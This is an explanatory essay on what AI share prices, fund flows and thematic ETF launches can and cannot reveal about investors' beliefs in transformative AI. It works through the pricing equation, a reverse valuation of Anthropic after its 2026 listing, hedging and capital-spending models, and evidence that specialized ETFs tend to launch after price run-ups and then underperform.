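# What hype-driven thematic investment reveals about reading AI forecasts from markets

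## What it takes to read a forecast from a price

Investors buy a share for what they expect it to bring in later, so people often treat share prices as forecasts, including forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index heavy in technology companies, has outpaced the broader market since 2015, and Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, notes that the gap has widened since 2023, as generative AI advanced. Funds built around AI are multiplying too. MarketWatch's *AI fever ignites a boom in thematic ETFs* (2026) reports 73 US launches of single-theme funds in 2026 by 19 October, compared with 39 in all of 2025. These trends raise the question of whether investors expect transformative AI.

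Transformative AI means AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, through either economic growth or a risk to human survival. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses nearly the same definition and separates belief in such AI from belief in profit opportunities that may never lead to widespread prosperity. The distinction matters because a company can become very valuable by selling chips or software into an economy that grows much as it did before.

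An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of assets, and its own shares trade on an exchange. The first American ETF, launched in 1993, held the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A thematic fund buys shares in companies linked to one idea, such as AI, robotics or memory chips; academic papers often call it a "specialized ETF". Fund flow is the money investors add to a fund minus the money they withdraw, excluding gains or losses on the fund's holdings. Price pressure is a price change caused by the volume of buying or selling rather than by new information about what the asset will pay.

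### Why a price might forecast well

The case for taking prices seriously as forecasts rests on the efficient market hypothesis. In the economist Eugene Fama's 1970 version, restated by Cochrane (2013) in *Eugene Fama*, a market is efficient if prices at each moment incorporate the available information about future values. Prices come to do so because traders compete for profit. When they learn something good about a company and think its shares are too cheap, they buy, which raises the price until the shares are no longer underpriced. The price can therefore contain a forecast even if no trader intended to make one.

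*AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish on artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, gives a Cold War example. After the public announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian, then at the RAND research institute, correctly concluded from these prices that the bomb used lithium, although the government had published nothing about the metal.

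The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, though. An efficient price can be wrong, and Chow and colleagues think it almost always is, but nobody can tell from public information whether it is too high or too low. Cochrane adds that an efficient market can also crash, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash. Nor can anyone test efficiency on its own. To show that a price ignored some information, a researcher must first know what return investors required for waiting and for bearing risk, which takes a model of how they price assets. If the test fails, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong. Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem in *My Life in Finance*. Anyone reading an AI forecast from a price has the same problem, because they need a pricing model too.

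The covid pandemic is recent and well documented, but commenters on Chow and colleagues' essay still disagreed about whether investors reacted to it too slowly. US shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, two weeks after one commenter's household had discussed stocking up. Another commenter pointed out that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence of international spread.

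### A one-dollar contract and a share

The easiest price to read is that of a contract that pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, traders on average give the event a chance of roughly 30%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, found conditions under which the price exactly equals the average belief. In their model, traders disagree about the probability, but rich and poor traders hold the same mix of beliefs. Each trader has logarithmic utility, so every doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, and the event affects their wealth only through the contract. Each trader's demand then rises linearly with the gap between belief and price, and the price that balances buyers against sellers is the average belief.

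If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is an average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Other attitudes to risk also move the price away from the average belief, though typically by no more than a percentage point when beliefs span ten points. The error grows as beliefs spread out and is largest for prices near zero or one dollar. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election stood at 55 cents, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz found this was close to traders' average belief under every set of assumptions they tried.

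A one-dollar contract on transformative AI would violate the condition about wealth because transformative AI, unlike an election, would change how rich most traders are. Some people might buy the contract as insurance against losing their livelihood, and others might refuse it because a dollar would be worth little in a world of plenty and nothing after extinction. Even the ideal contract's price would therefore need a correction before it could be read as a forecast. A share price is harder still to interpret, because it depends on profits over decades and across every future investors can imagine, including those in which AI is useful but not transformative.

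### The pricing equation

Economists write the price of any asset in one line:

*p* = E(*m* × *x*)

Here *x* is the payoff, which for a share is the next dividend plus the price at which the holder can sell afterwards. The discount factor, *m*, is the value today of one unit of spending in a given possible future. E is the expected value, the sum of *m* times *x* across all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, stresses that *m* varies between futures but is the same for every asset.

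Cochrane's *Consumption-Based Model and Overview* derives the equation from an investor's choice about how much to save. The investor keeps buying until the enjoyment lost by spending a little less today equals the enjoyment they expect from the payoff. An extra dollar matters less to people who are spending a lot, so *m* is lower in futures where people are richer. In Cochrane's standard version, *m* equals β × (spending now ÷ spending later)^γ, where β measures patience and γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as spending rises.

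In an invented example, a share will pay $100 next period if nothing unusual happens. With flat spending and β at 0.95, its price is $95. Suppose investors then give transformative AI a 10% chance. The table keeps that probability fixed and varies the other assumptions.

| If transformative AI arrives | Share pays | Value today of $1 then | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending triples, payoff triples, γ = 1 | $300 | $0.32 | $95 |
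| Spending triples, payoff triples, γ = 2 | $300 | $0.11 | $89 |
| Spending triples, payoff rises tenfold, γ = 1 | $1,000 | $0.32 | $117 |
| Investors' own spending falls by a quarter, payoff triples, γ = 4 | $300 | $3.00 | $176 |
| Humanity dies out | $0 | $0 | $86 |

The same belief is compatible with prices from $86 to $176. In the top row the price does not move, because the payoff triples but a dollar loses two-thirds of its value. These effects would cancel even if investors were certain that transformative AI was coming.

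The equation also has no term for price pressure. Someone who wants to allow for it can add one:

observed price = E(*m* × *x*) + price pressure

When savers put money into a fund for memory-chip makers, the manager has to buy those companies' shares at almost any price. If few holders want to sell, the price rises even though nobody has learned anything about chips. Cochrane describes the reverse: hedge funds that have borrowed heavily lose money and sell, and prices fall if there are too few buyers. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but they cannot always do so, because of what economists call limits to arbitrage. We could keep the original equation exact by including these effects in *m*, but *m* would then no longer measure how rich people expect to be, which is the part relevant to AI.

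### Five questions, in order

We can work out what price a given belief would justify by answering the questions about payoff, ownership and the value of money. We also have to answer the questions about traders and horizon to find out whether anyone based the actual price on such a belief.

1. What does the asset pay if transformative AI arrives? In an appendix to their essay, Chow and colleagues put this objection to share prices first. AI companies can earn high profits only if humanity keeps control of the technology or at least survives it, and after extinction a share is worth nothing. High AI share prices can therefore reflect hope of a good outcome. They cannot register an expectation of the worst one.

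2. Who captures the gain? It might go to customers, to private owners, or to a state that nationalises the developer. The funds named after OpenAI and Anthropic that Harbor Capital Advisors launched in August 2026 hold shares in the labs' partners and backers, MarketWatch reports, so their buyers are betting on the neighbours. A commenter on the appendix defended semiconductor shares as the exception: chipmakers are mostly listed, private rivals struggle to unseat them, and they gain whenever demand for computing rises. The commenter would look at their price relative to other shares. That is a fair answer on ownership. But it does not separate transformative AI from a very large computer boom, and it is blind to extinction, because Andrews and Farboodi show that the price ratio of two assets paying out on the same date depends only on beliefs about futures in which money still has value.

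3. How do people value money in that future? Chow and colleagues argue that AI may raise profits and also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, with no obvious net effect on shares. Chen gets a clear effect by assuming that most households lose out. They buy AI shares as partial insurance, since the shares pay best just when their owners are poor, and a 1% yearly chance of such an event is enough to roughly double the price of AI shares, relative to dividends, compared with other shares. AI agents wrote the model and the text from Chen's outline, and the result leans on the assumed severity of the loss, as in the fourth row of the table. Still, the logic is sound, and it means that fear and a small probability can produce a high price.

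4. Who is trading, and why? One critic of Chow and colleagues doubted that traders have any probability of transformative AI in their heads, in which case no price could reveal it. Another reader replied that this hardly matters, because people have a large incentive to hunt for important probabilities they are ignoring. The reply is convincing for next year's earnings, where errors soon cost money, and less so for an event that might be decades away. Meanwhile some buyers want insurance, some have seen a fund in the news, and some are fund managers with cash to place.

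5. Over what horizon? A share's payoff includes its next price, so a trader who plans to sell in six months needs a view of what others will pay in six months and no view of the 2040s. One commenter on the essay said that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money. Another guessed that a fair number of market participants have something like a probability for transformative AI within five or perhaps ten years, and that basically none have one for thirty.

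### Level, change and flow

News about AI and markets tends to conflate three signals: how high a price is, how far it has just moved, and how much money has gone into a fund.

The level of a price is the hardest to use, because it depends on all five answers. Turning it into an implied forecast, the belief about the future that would justify the price, requires an explicit assumption about each. Cochrane shows that when US shares have been expensive relative to dividends, seven years of low returns have reliably followed, without a rise in dividends, earnings or profits. For the market as a whole, then, a high level has mostly meant that investors accepted lower returns or were too optimistic. AI shares could be an exception, but a forecast read from their price level would need evidence that they are.

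Reading a forecast from a price change over a short window requires fewer assumptions than reading one from the price itself. Andrews and Farboodi show that the change approximately equals the change in the expected value of *m* × *x*, so anything that stays constant over the window, including an error in the price, cancels out. But other news may arrive in the same window, and prices respond only to surprises. When Microsoft confirmed its investment in OpenAI in early 2023, its shares rose by about 1%, which is within an ordinary day's variation. Traders may have expected little from OpenAI, or they may have already counted on the deal. We also can't tell from a price change how likely people thought transformative AI was beforehand.

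Fund flows measure the money investors add or withdraw, not prices. ETFGI's *ETF Industry in the United States Reports Record Assets of US$16.36 Trillion* (2026) also reports net inflows of $1.41 trillion for January to August. Only the inflows measure money that investors added, since total assets also grow when share prices rise. In Europe, thematic funds had by October 2026 taken in more than in all of 2025, with semiconductor funds ahead of defence funds, according to *Themed ETFs are making a comeback* (2026). These flows show which products savers chose, but not what the savers, or the people who sold to the funds, believed about AI. Fund launches are even less direct evidence of those beliefs, because fund companies build products around whatever already excites investors and charge more for them, as Lake (2026) reports in *Niche ETFs are everywhere*.

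Prices can also move without any flow of money, if investors all revise their views at once and hardly anyone trades. When a record inflow coincides with a jump in AI share prices, the inflow may have caused the jump. In that case, treating both as signs of belief counts the same money twice.

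## Working out what AI share prices imply

Analysts usually value a company by forecasting its revenue and deriving a price from that forecast. In a reverse valuation, they start from the price and solve for the revenue that would justify it. The result is an implied revenue forecast for one company. Converting that forecast into a probability of transformative AI takes a second calculation with its own assumptions.

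### From a price to a revenue

Anthropic is a convenient company to try this on because AI is its whole business. It went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. That is $68 billion a year, so buyers paid about 22 times annualized revenue.

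Current profits are little help in judging whether that was too much. The S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before listing, shows a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the loss to notes that the company had to revalue because its own stock had gone up, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. But Anthropic has also signed deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing, including $70 billion in the next twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). That $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current rate. Anyone valuing the company therefore has to guess what it will earn once growth settles down.

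The calculation needs four guesses:

1. When does rapid growth end? Say in ten years, with nothing paid to shareholders until then.
2. What yearly return do investors require? This is the discount rate. At 10%, $1.5 trillion today has to become $3.9 trillion in ten years.
3. How fast do payouts grow after that? If they grow at 4% a year forever and investors require 10%, the first year's payout must be 6% of the company's value, or $233 billion.
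4. What is the long-run profit margin, meaning the cash left for shareholders from each dollar of revenue after costs, taxes and investment? At 25%, a payout of $233 billion takes revenue of about $930 billion.

In one line:

revenue = market value × (1 + discount rate)^10 × (discount rate − later growth) ÷ margin

Anthropic's revenue would therefore need to grow by nearly 30% a year, reaching about fourteen times its present level by 2037. The next table shows the results with different guesses.

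| Changed assumption | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| None | $930 billion |
| Discount rate 8% | $520 billion |
| Discount rate 15% | $2.7 trillion |
| Margin 56% | $410 billion |
| Margin 10% | $2.3 trillion |
| Later growth 6% | $620 billion |
| Later growth 2% | $1.2 trillion |
| Rapid growth ends after 5 years | $580 billion |
| Rapid growth ends after 15 years | $1.5 trillion |
| Company issues 2% more shares every year | $1.1 trillion |
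| Discount rate 8% and margin 56% | $230 billion |
| Discount rate 15% and margin 10% | $6.7 trillion |

None of these values is outlandish. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses a required return of 15% after inflation for capital in the AI sector, taken from a published range of 10% to 25%. The chipmaker Nvidia earned a margin of 56% in the quarter to October 2026, when, by its own figures, it made $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. Hard competition on price might leave a margin of 10%.

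Two other corrections are small compared with these, and they work in opposite directions. The shares jumped on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which raises the revenue needed in proportion. But the company already held $131 billion by Mowshowitz's count, and it raised nearly $118 billion more from the public offering and a private sale to business partners (Anthropic, 2026). If it never had to spend that cash, every figure in the table would fall by about a sixth.

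Nvidia has sales of $463 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate and expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In the central case, Anthropic would sell about twice as much in 2037 as Nvidia sells now. With Nvidia's margin, it would need less revenue than Nvidia already has. That would be an extraordinary business, but it could exist without living standards changing much. Living standards would be more likely to change if revenue reached $6.7 trillion, about a fifth of what the United States now produces in a year. The price of $83 is compatible with both outcomes.

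The formula also assumes a single future, but buyers at $83 were averaging over many possible ones. If they thought the company had a 50% chance of ending up worthless, they would have to expect twice as much revenue in the good case, or about $1.9 trillion. The same price can therefore reflect a modest forecast that buyers are confident in or a very high one that few of them think is likely.

### From a price to a probability

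A toy case shows what happens when we try to separate the two. An invented firm is worth 100 if transformative AI never arrives and 400 if it does. Its shares trade at 130. If *p* is the probability of transformative AI, then

130 = (1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × 400

and *p* is 30 ÷ 300, or 10%. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the price at 130.

| Changed assumption | Implied probability |
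|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The firm is worth only 200 with transformative AI | 30% |
| Money in that future counts half as much | 30% |
| Money in that future counts one and a half times as much | 6% |
| Buying pressure has added a tenth to the price | about 6% |
| The firm is worth 120 without transformative AI | about 4% |
| The extra 300 comes ten years later, discounted at 10% a year | about 26% |
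| In a third of the futures with transformative AI, everyone dies | 18% |

In the rows about money, the discount factor from the pricing equation makes the 400 worth either 200 or 600 today. In the row about buying pressure, the investors' own valuation is 130 ÷ 1.1, or about 118, so they value the chance of transformative AI at about 18, not 30.

Changes can also cancel out, as they did in the earlier $95 example. If the firm is worth 200 with transformative AI but money counts half as much in that case, no probability of transformative AI can explain a price of 130.

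As the row about timing shows, a 10% probability is incomplete without an arrival date. The 400 is a present value, so it depends on an assumed date. A 10% chance of an early arrival and a 26% chance of one a decade later can produce the same price, so the price alone is little help in judging how soon AI will transform the economy.

The least reliable number is probably the 100, because nobody observes what a company would be worth if everyone ruled out transformative AI. Under the central assumptions for Anthropic, an investor who expected $620 billion of revenue without transformative AI would value the company at $1 trillion and attribute the other $500 billion of its $1.5 trillion valuation to the chance of transformative AI. An investor who expected $930 billion would attribute none of the valuation to that chance. Both revenue figures are guesses, since Anthropic's revenue has just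 grown twelvefold in a year.

### Who captures the gains

The 400 is uncertain for a different reason. It depends on how much of the benefit from transformative AI goes to shareholders, and that could be a small part.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output. If several companies sell models of similar quality, none can charge much more than its costs, and customers keep most of the benefit as cheaper or better goods. If customers keep 80%, AI companies have revenue of $2 trillion. Staff, chipmakers, power companies and tax authorities take three-quarters of that, leaving $500 billion. Half of this goes to the owners of private companies and the other $250 billion, or 2.5% of the total gain, to shareholders in listed companies. If customers kept 95% instead, those shareholders would receive about $60 billion from the same $10 trillion gain.

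Some of the deductions go to other listed companies. AI developers spend heavily on chips, and Nvidia keeps 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct production costs, so low margins at a developer can mean high margins at its supplier. A fund that owns both is less exposed to how they split the money, but just as exposed to how much customers and governments take.

Wages are harder to predict. Researchers every laboratory wants to hire can bargain for a large share of the profit, at least until AI does their work. Taxes would probably rise if a few companies earned a large part of national income while many people lost their jobs. A government could even take a company over, for security reasons or because voters demanded it. A 20% chance of a takeover without compensation cuts shareholders' expected payoff by 20%, even if the technology does everything its developers hope.

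A company may also bind itself to aims other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders. Shareholders may still do very well, but they could not force the company to maximise their payout, and this limit would matter most in the futures where the most money was at stake.

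For most of the period in which people have cited AI share prices as forecasts, the leading independent laboratories had no public share price. A private funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, six months before the public could buy shares. The public offering covered 1.127 billion shares out of roughly 18 billion, or about 6% of the company. Ortutay reports that OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027.

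All these leaks make share prices understate the benefits of AI. But AI companies can grow by taking business from other firms, or by replacing workers and keeping part of the saving, and their owners then gain much more than the economy does. We therefore can't multiply a rise in AI shares by a fixed factor to get the gain in living standards, and it is unclear even whether the rise overstates or understates that gain.

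### Paying more out of fear

Investors may push up AI valuations by buying shares as insurance against losing out to AI, even if they don't expect bigger profits or think them more likely. Chen makes this hedging argument, and Andrews and Farboodi cite it as a reason why AI progress might raise share prices.

In Chen's model, each year has a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. When one happens, total spending in the economy rises by half, but ordinary investors' share of it halves, so their own spending falls by a quarter. The gains go to the owners of private AI capital, which ordinary investors cannot buy. This capital includes founders' stakes, shares in unlisted companies and firms that nobody has founded yet. Ordinary investors can buy listed AI shares, whose dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, compared with 1.2 times for other listed companies.

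How much they will pay depends on γ in the pricing equation, which Chen sets to 4. A dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to someone whose spending has fallen by a quarter (1 ÷ 0.75⁴), and AI shares also pay more than three times as much in that situation.

With a 1% chance of a singularity each year and no risk of extinction, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. With a 0.1% chance, the ratios are 10.4 and 9.8.

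To see how much of that premium is fear, we can solve Chen's equations again, counting a dollar the same after a singularity as before it. AI shares fall from 26.5 to about 11.8 times dividends, and other shares to about 9.7. Most of the premium disappears, even though the probability is still 1% and the dividends are the same. An observer who saw a ratio of 26.5 and ignored the fear would infer a probability of just over 5% a year, five times what the investors in the model believe.

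If investors expect a risk of extinction, this has the opposite effect and lowers the price of AI shares, because no share can insure its owner against extinction. In the model, AI shares fall from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends if one singularity in five kills everyone.

It is much less certain that real investors behave like this. Chen has no data on why anyone bought AI shares. Chen's evidence is that the Nasdaq has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, and Chen concedes that growing earnings explain part of the gap. The argument also assumes that listed AI shares would pay off in a singularity, which any of the leaks described above could prevent. If the profits went to private laboratories or to firms founded later, listed shares would be poor insurance, and investors who feared a singularity would have no reason to pay extra for them.

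In the model, the premium would mostly vanish if ordinary investors could buy the private AI capital, and it would shrink if they expected the government to compensate them by taxing the winners. So once the big laboratories list their shares, older AI shares should become less valuable as insurance, a prediction that events may test. A fall in their price would only weakly confirm it, however, because hundreds of billions of dollars of new shares could also depress AI prices by competing for the same savings.

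### Reading a forecast from what companies build

Companies' investment spending, like their share prices, reflects beliefs about AI. Wachter and Wachter look at how much the largest technology companies spend on data centres, chips and other equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and expected to spend about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is 2.4% of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s.

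Wachter and Wachter infer beliefs from this spending by assuming that the companies are not deliberately wasting money. A company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth just earns its cost. In their model, if a technology becomes twice as productive, the amount of equipment worth owning doubles. The size of the build-out therefore shows how much the managers think the technology has improved.

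The arithmetic is short. AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace what wore out, the companies owned four times that much, or $620 billion. Over 2024 to 2027 they spend a total of $2,452 billion, including an estimate for 2027. Suppose productivity has become *x* times as high. The companies have to replace a quarter of the old equipment, expand the stock to *x* times its old size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three following years:

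2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (*x* − 1) + 0.75*x*)

The solution is *x* = 2.7. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, but if spending stayed at its 2026 level that year, *x* would still be 2.4.

AI accounted for about 3% of output before the boom, so even this jump adds only 5% to GDP by 2030. That is modest for transformative AI but high compared with the estimate of Daron Acemoglu, an economist who adds up the tasks AI can perform and expects it to raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. To reach larger numbers, Wachter and Wachter allow for two more booms of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% probability.

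| Further booms by 2030 | Assumed probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, not because they derived it from the spending data. They cite the wide spread of published AI forecasts to justify this choice. The companies' past and planned spending supports the first row. The other two rows show how much more would follow if progress continued.

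Their best-known figure, expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, comes instead from dividends and the return investors require. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends worth 1.06% of their market value. If investors require about 8% a year after inflation, dividends have to grow by the remaining 7%. Wachter and Wachter attribute that growth to AI booms, which would need a probability of about 4% a year after 2030 to produce it. This is a reverse valuation of the whole market, and it has all the weaknesses of the one for Anthropic. For example, assuming a required return one percentage point lower reduces the implied growth by one point.

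Dividends also leave out share buybacks. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter, while a quarterly dividend at its current rate costs only about $6 billion. If buybacks brought total payouts for the S&P 500 to 3% of market value, implied payout growth would be 5% rather than 7%. The 7% is also an average over very different simulated paths, and in 44% of them no boom arrives in the twenty years after 2030.

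The estimate from spending is more reliable than one from share prices. A trader can profit by selling to someone more optimistic, but a company that has bought chips needs customers soon, because the chips last about four years. Its managers also see orders and contracts before the public does. The discount rate, which changed the Anthropic result by a factor of five, cancels out of the equation for *x* as long as it stayed constant while spending rose. Investment can also reflect gains that shareholders never receive, because companies that compete away all their excess profits still have to build the capacity to serve their customers.

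Managers can all make the same mistake. Wachter and Wachter recall the fibre-optic cables of the late 1990s, which companies laid for demand that did not come. They also consider a race in which each company builds as if it will win the whole market. Calculated separately for each company on that assumption, the implied productivity jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each still seems to expect a large improvement. But if they cannot all win, some of the equipment will go to waste and GDP will grow by less. Managers could also err in the other direction, since cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly, would build less than the technology justified.

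Cheap money is another possible explanation. As a rough estimate from the model, if enthusiasm for AI had lowered the required return from 15% to 10%, companies would want about 22% more equipment with no change in productivity. That is far too little to account for a 2.7-fold increase.

Investors' enthusiasm can also raise spending on AI by funding the customers. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for Amazon in 2027 rests partly on computing that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to use, and Anthropic has just raised much of the money for its commitments by selling shares. If those shares had sold for less, Amazon might have had less reason to build. The investment signal therefore depends partly on what investors will pay for shares, and it adds the least independent evidence when the companies ordering the computing rely on new investors to pay for it.

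## Checking when thematic funds are launched

People also cite new AI funds as evidence that investors expect AI to transform the economy. A fund company can launch an ETF in as little as 75 days, so launches can closely follow the public mood. The returns that usually follow a launch show how far to trust that mood as a guide to what shares are worth.

### Returns after launch

*Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,007 American ETFs between 1993 and 2019, including those that later closed. All of them tracked an index of mostly US shares, and most of the analysis starts in 2000. The figures here are from the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023, which puts the yearly loss of specialized funds at 3.2%. A July 2021 working paper by Ben-David and colleagues put it at 3.1%.

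The sample included 508 broad-based funds, which tracked indexes covering much of the market, and 499 specialized funds. Of the specialized funds, 404 followed a single industry or sector, and 95 were thematic in the strict sense, following several industries linked by an idea such as clean energy or AI. The median specialized fund held 56 companies and charged 0.57% a year, while the median broad-based fund held 263 and charged 0.35%.

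To judge returns fairly, Ben-David and colleagues subtracted what each fund's risks would be expected to earn. They fitted this equation to monthly returns:

fund return − Treasury bill return = α + *b* × market + *s* × size + *h* × value + *m* × momentum + error

The four terms after α measure how far the fund moves with the whole market, with small companies, with cheap companies and with recent winners. α is the remaining, risk-adjusted return. A fund that drops 20% only because the whole market drops 20% has an α of about zero.

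| Risk-adjusted return per year | Broad-based | Specialized |
|---|---|---|
| All funds | −0.2% | −3.2% |
| First five years after launch | −1.6% | −5.9% |
| Later years | −0.4% | −1.4% |

Only the −3.2% and the −5.9% are statistically distinguishable from zero. Ben-David and colleagues also estimated α for each month of fund age from one to sixty and added up the results. For specialized funds, the total was about −30% over the five years.

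On average over the whole period, new specialized funds earned about as much as Treasury bills, so savers did not lose 30% of their money. Between 2010 and 2019, new thematic funds earned 6.6% a year more than Treasury bills, but their risk-adjusted return was about −9% a year. Their owners made money, but would have made much more in an ordinary index fund.

The 30% is also near the top of the range the study supports. Specialized funds tend to hold fast-growing, unprofitable companies, and such companies had poor returns in these years whether or not a fund held them. Adjusting for this reduces the loss in the first five years from 5.9% a year to about 4%. Counting every fund equally, instead of giving large funds more weight, reduces it to 3.5%. An earlier study by Brightman, Li and Liu found roughly flat returns after launch, but it left out funds that closed within three years and covered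 a period with fewer specialized launches.

### The rise before launch

Many of the indexes that these funds track are older than the funds, so Ben-David and colleagues could trace them from three years before launch. Sector and thematic indexes rose by more than their risks would explain before launch, then lost those gains afterward. From two years to six months before launch, the shares that specialized funds would go on to hold beat the market by about 1% a month. These shares were expensive relative to sales, and more traders were betting against them than against the shares in new broad-based funds.

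Press coverage of these companies was unusually favourable before launch and became much less so within a year. Analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth likewise rose until the launch and fell afterwards. Actual earnings growth over the next two years was far below the forecasts made just before launch.

Fees explain little of the loss. Specialized funds charged only about 0.15 percentage points a year more than broad-based ones, while the gap in risk-adjusted returns was about three points. The indexes, which charge no fees, show the same fall, and so do the shares. A strategy of buying the five largest holdings of every specialized fund from the past twelve months would have lost between 4% and 6% a year after adjusting for risk. This last result matters most for reading forecasts from share prices, because it means the shares did poorly as well as the funds.

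Another possible explanation is that savers accept low returns from specialized funds as insurance against some danger. If so, shares that move against these funds should earn extra returns, because their owners are exposed to that danger. Ben-David and colleagues sorted US shares into five groups by how closely they moved with specialized funds, and found that the group that moved with them least earned no reliable extra return.

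Buyers also did not treat specialized funds as insurance. Soon after launch, 92% of specialized funds were taking in more money than they paid out, compared with 85% of broad-based funds. That share then fell faster for specialized funds, and their investors reacted more strongly to bad months. By the end of 2019, 30% of specialized funds had closed, compared with 17% of broad-based funds.

These tests make insurance an unlikely motive for buying thematic funds in general. They are weaker evidence against Chen's hedging argument, which concerns a single theme and an event that has never happened, because insurance against a disaster looks like a poor investment in any period without one.

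Ben-David and colleagues conclude that issuers cater to investors who expect recent gains to continue. Investors put money into specialized funds after good returns, with almost no regard for fees. On Robinhood, a share-trading app popular with small investors, the number of users holding the shares in a fund's portfolio peaked just before the fund launched. Expecting gains to continue should do the most damage after large gains. Specialized funds whose holdings had risen more than the median before launch did go on to lose 0.57% a month after adjusting for risk, while the others lost nothing.

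Issuers have a good reason to cater to such investors. At the end of 2019, specialized funds held 18% of the money in the ETFs studied but brought in about 35% of the fees. The study includes no observations of how issuers choose their themes, though, and issuers may not believe that prices are too high. Savers ask for a theme after its prices have risen, so an issuer who just launches what they ask for will also tend to launch after a rise.

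### The waves of 2021 and 2026

MarketWatch gives Morningstar's count of US thematic launches for each year since 2020.

| Year | Thematic ETFs launched in the US |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 49 |
| 2021 | 90 |
| 2022 | 59 |
| 2023 | 40 |
| 2024 | 25 |
| 2025 | 39 |
| 2026, to 19 October | 73 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 91 launches, level with 2021. The earlier wave was worldwide. Morningstar's *Guide to Thematic Funds* (2022) puts global launches in 2021 at more than double the previous record of 271, set in 2020. AI shares had been rising since 2023, but US launches kept falling until 2024, and issuers began launching many funds again only when the rise was well advanced.

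The AI funds launched in 2026 cover narrow parts of the industry. The Roundhill Memory ETF, which buys shares in memory-chip makers, launched in April and took in money so quickly that competitors tried to repeat its success. "Everyone is trying to come up with the next DRAM," Matthew Tuttle, who runs a rival issuer, told MarketWatch, using the fund's ticker symbol. His firm launched a fund in May for companies that use laser light to move data inside data centres, and another in October for humanoid robots. BlackRock, the largest of these issuers, also listed a robotics fund in October. Other issuers offer funds for cooling equipment and for inference, the running of trained models.

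A fund's label can be a poor guide to its contents. *Wall Street Just Launched an ETF for Large Language Models* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a fund meant to invest in companies that build chatbots and similar systems. Its largest holding is a social media company, about a third of the fund is in Hong Kong, and it holds neither of the two best-known AI developers. *The Anti-AI ETF Is Here* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a fund for people who want to avoid AI. It holds makers of engines, trucks and air conditioners, and its largest holding may already be profiting from the AI boom.

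Harbor Capital Advisors took labelling furthest by naming funds after individual AI laboratories. Its August funds for OpenAI and Anthropic belong to a set of five, with others for Google DeepMind, Meta AI and SpaceXAI. Harbor Capital scores listed companies on their ties to each laboratory, for instance as investors, chip suppliers, distributors or customers, and its managers use the scores to choose holdings. The laboratories have no connection with the funds. Each fund charges 0.59% a year, and the DeepMind fund has 19.9% of its money in Google, according to Webull's *OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX Fuel Harbor’s New AI ETF Strategy*.

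Ultumus' *New Listings*, a commentary from a company that sells ETF data, points out that most of these laboratories buy from the same suppliers. An investor who bought three of the funds to back three laboratories might own much the same companies in each and pay three fees. The price of the Anthropic fund is therefore a poor measure of what investors think of Anthropic in particular.

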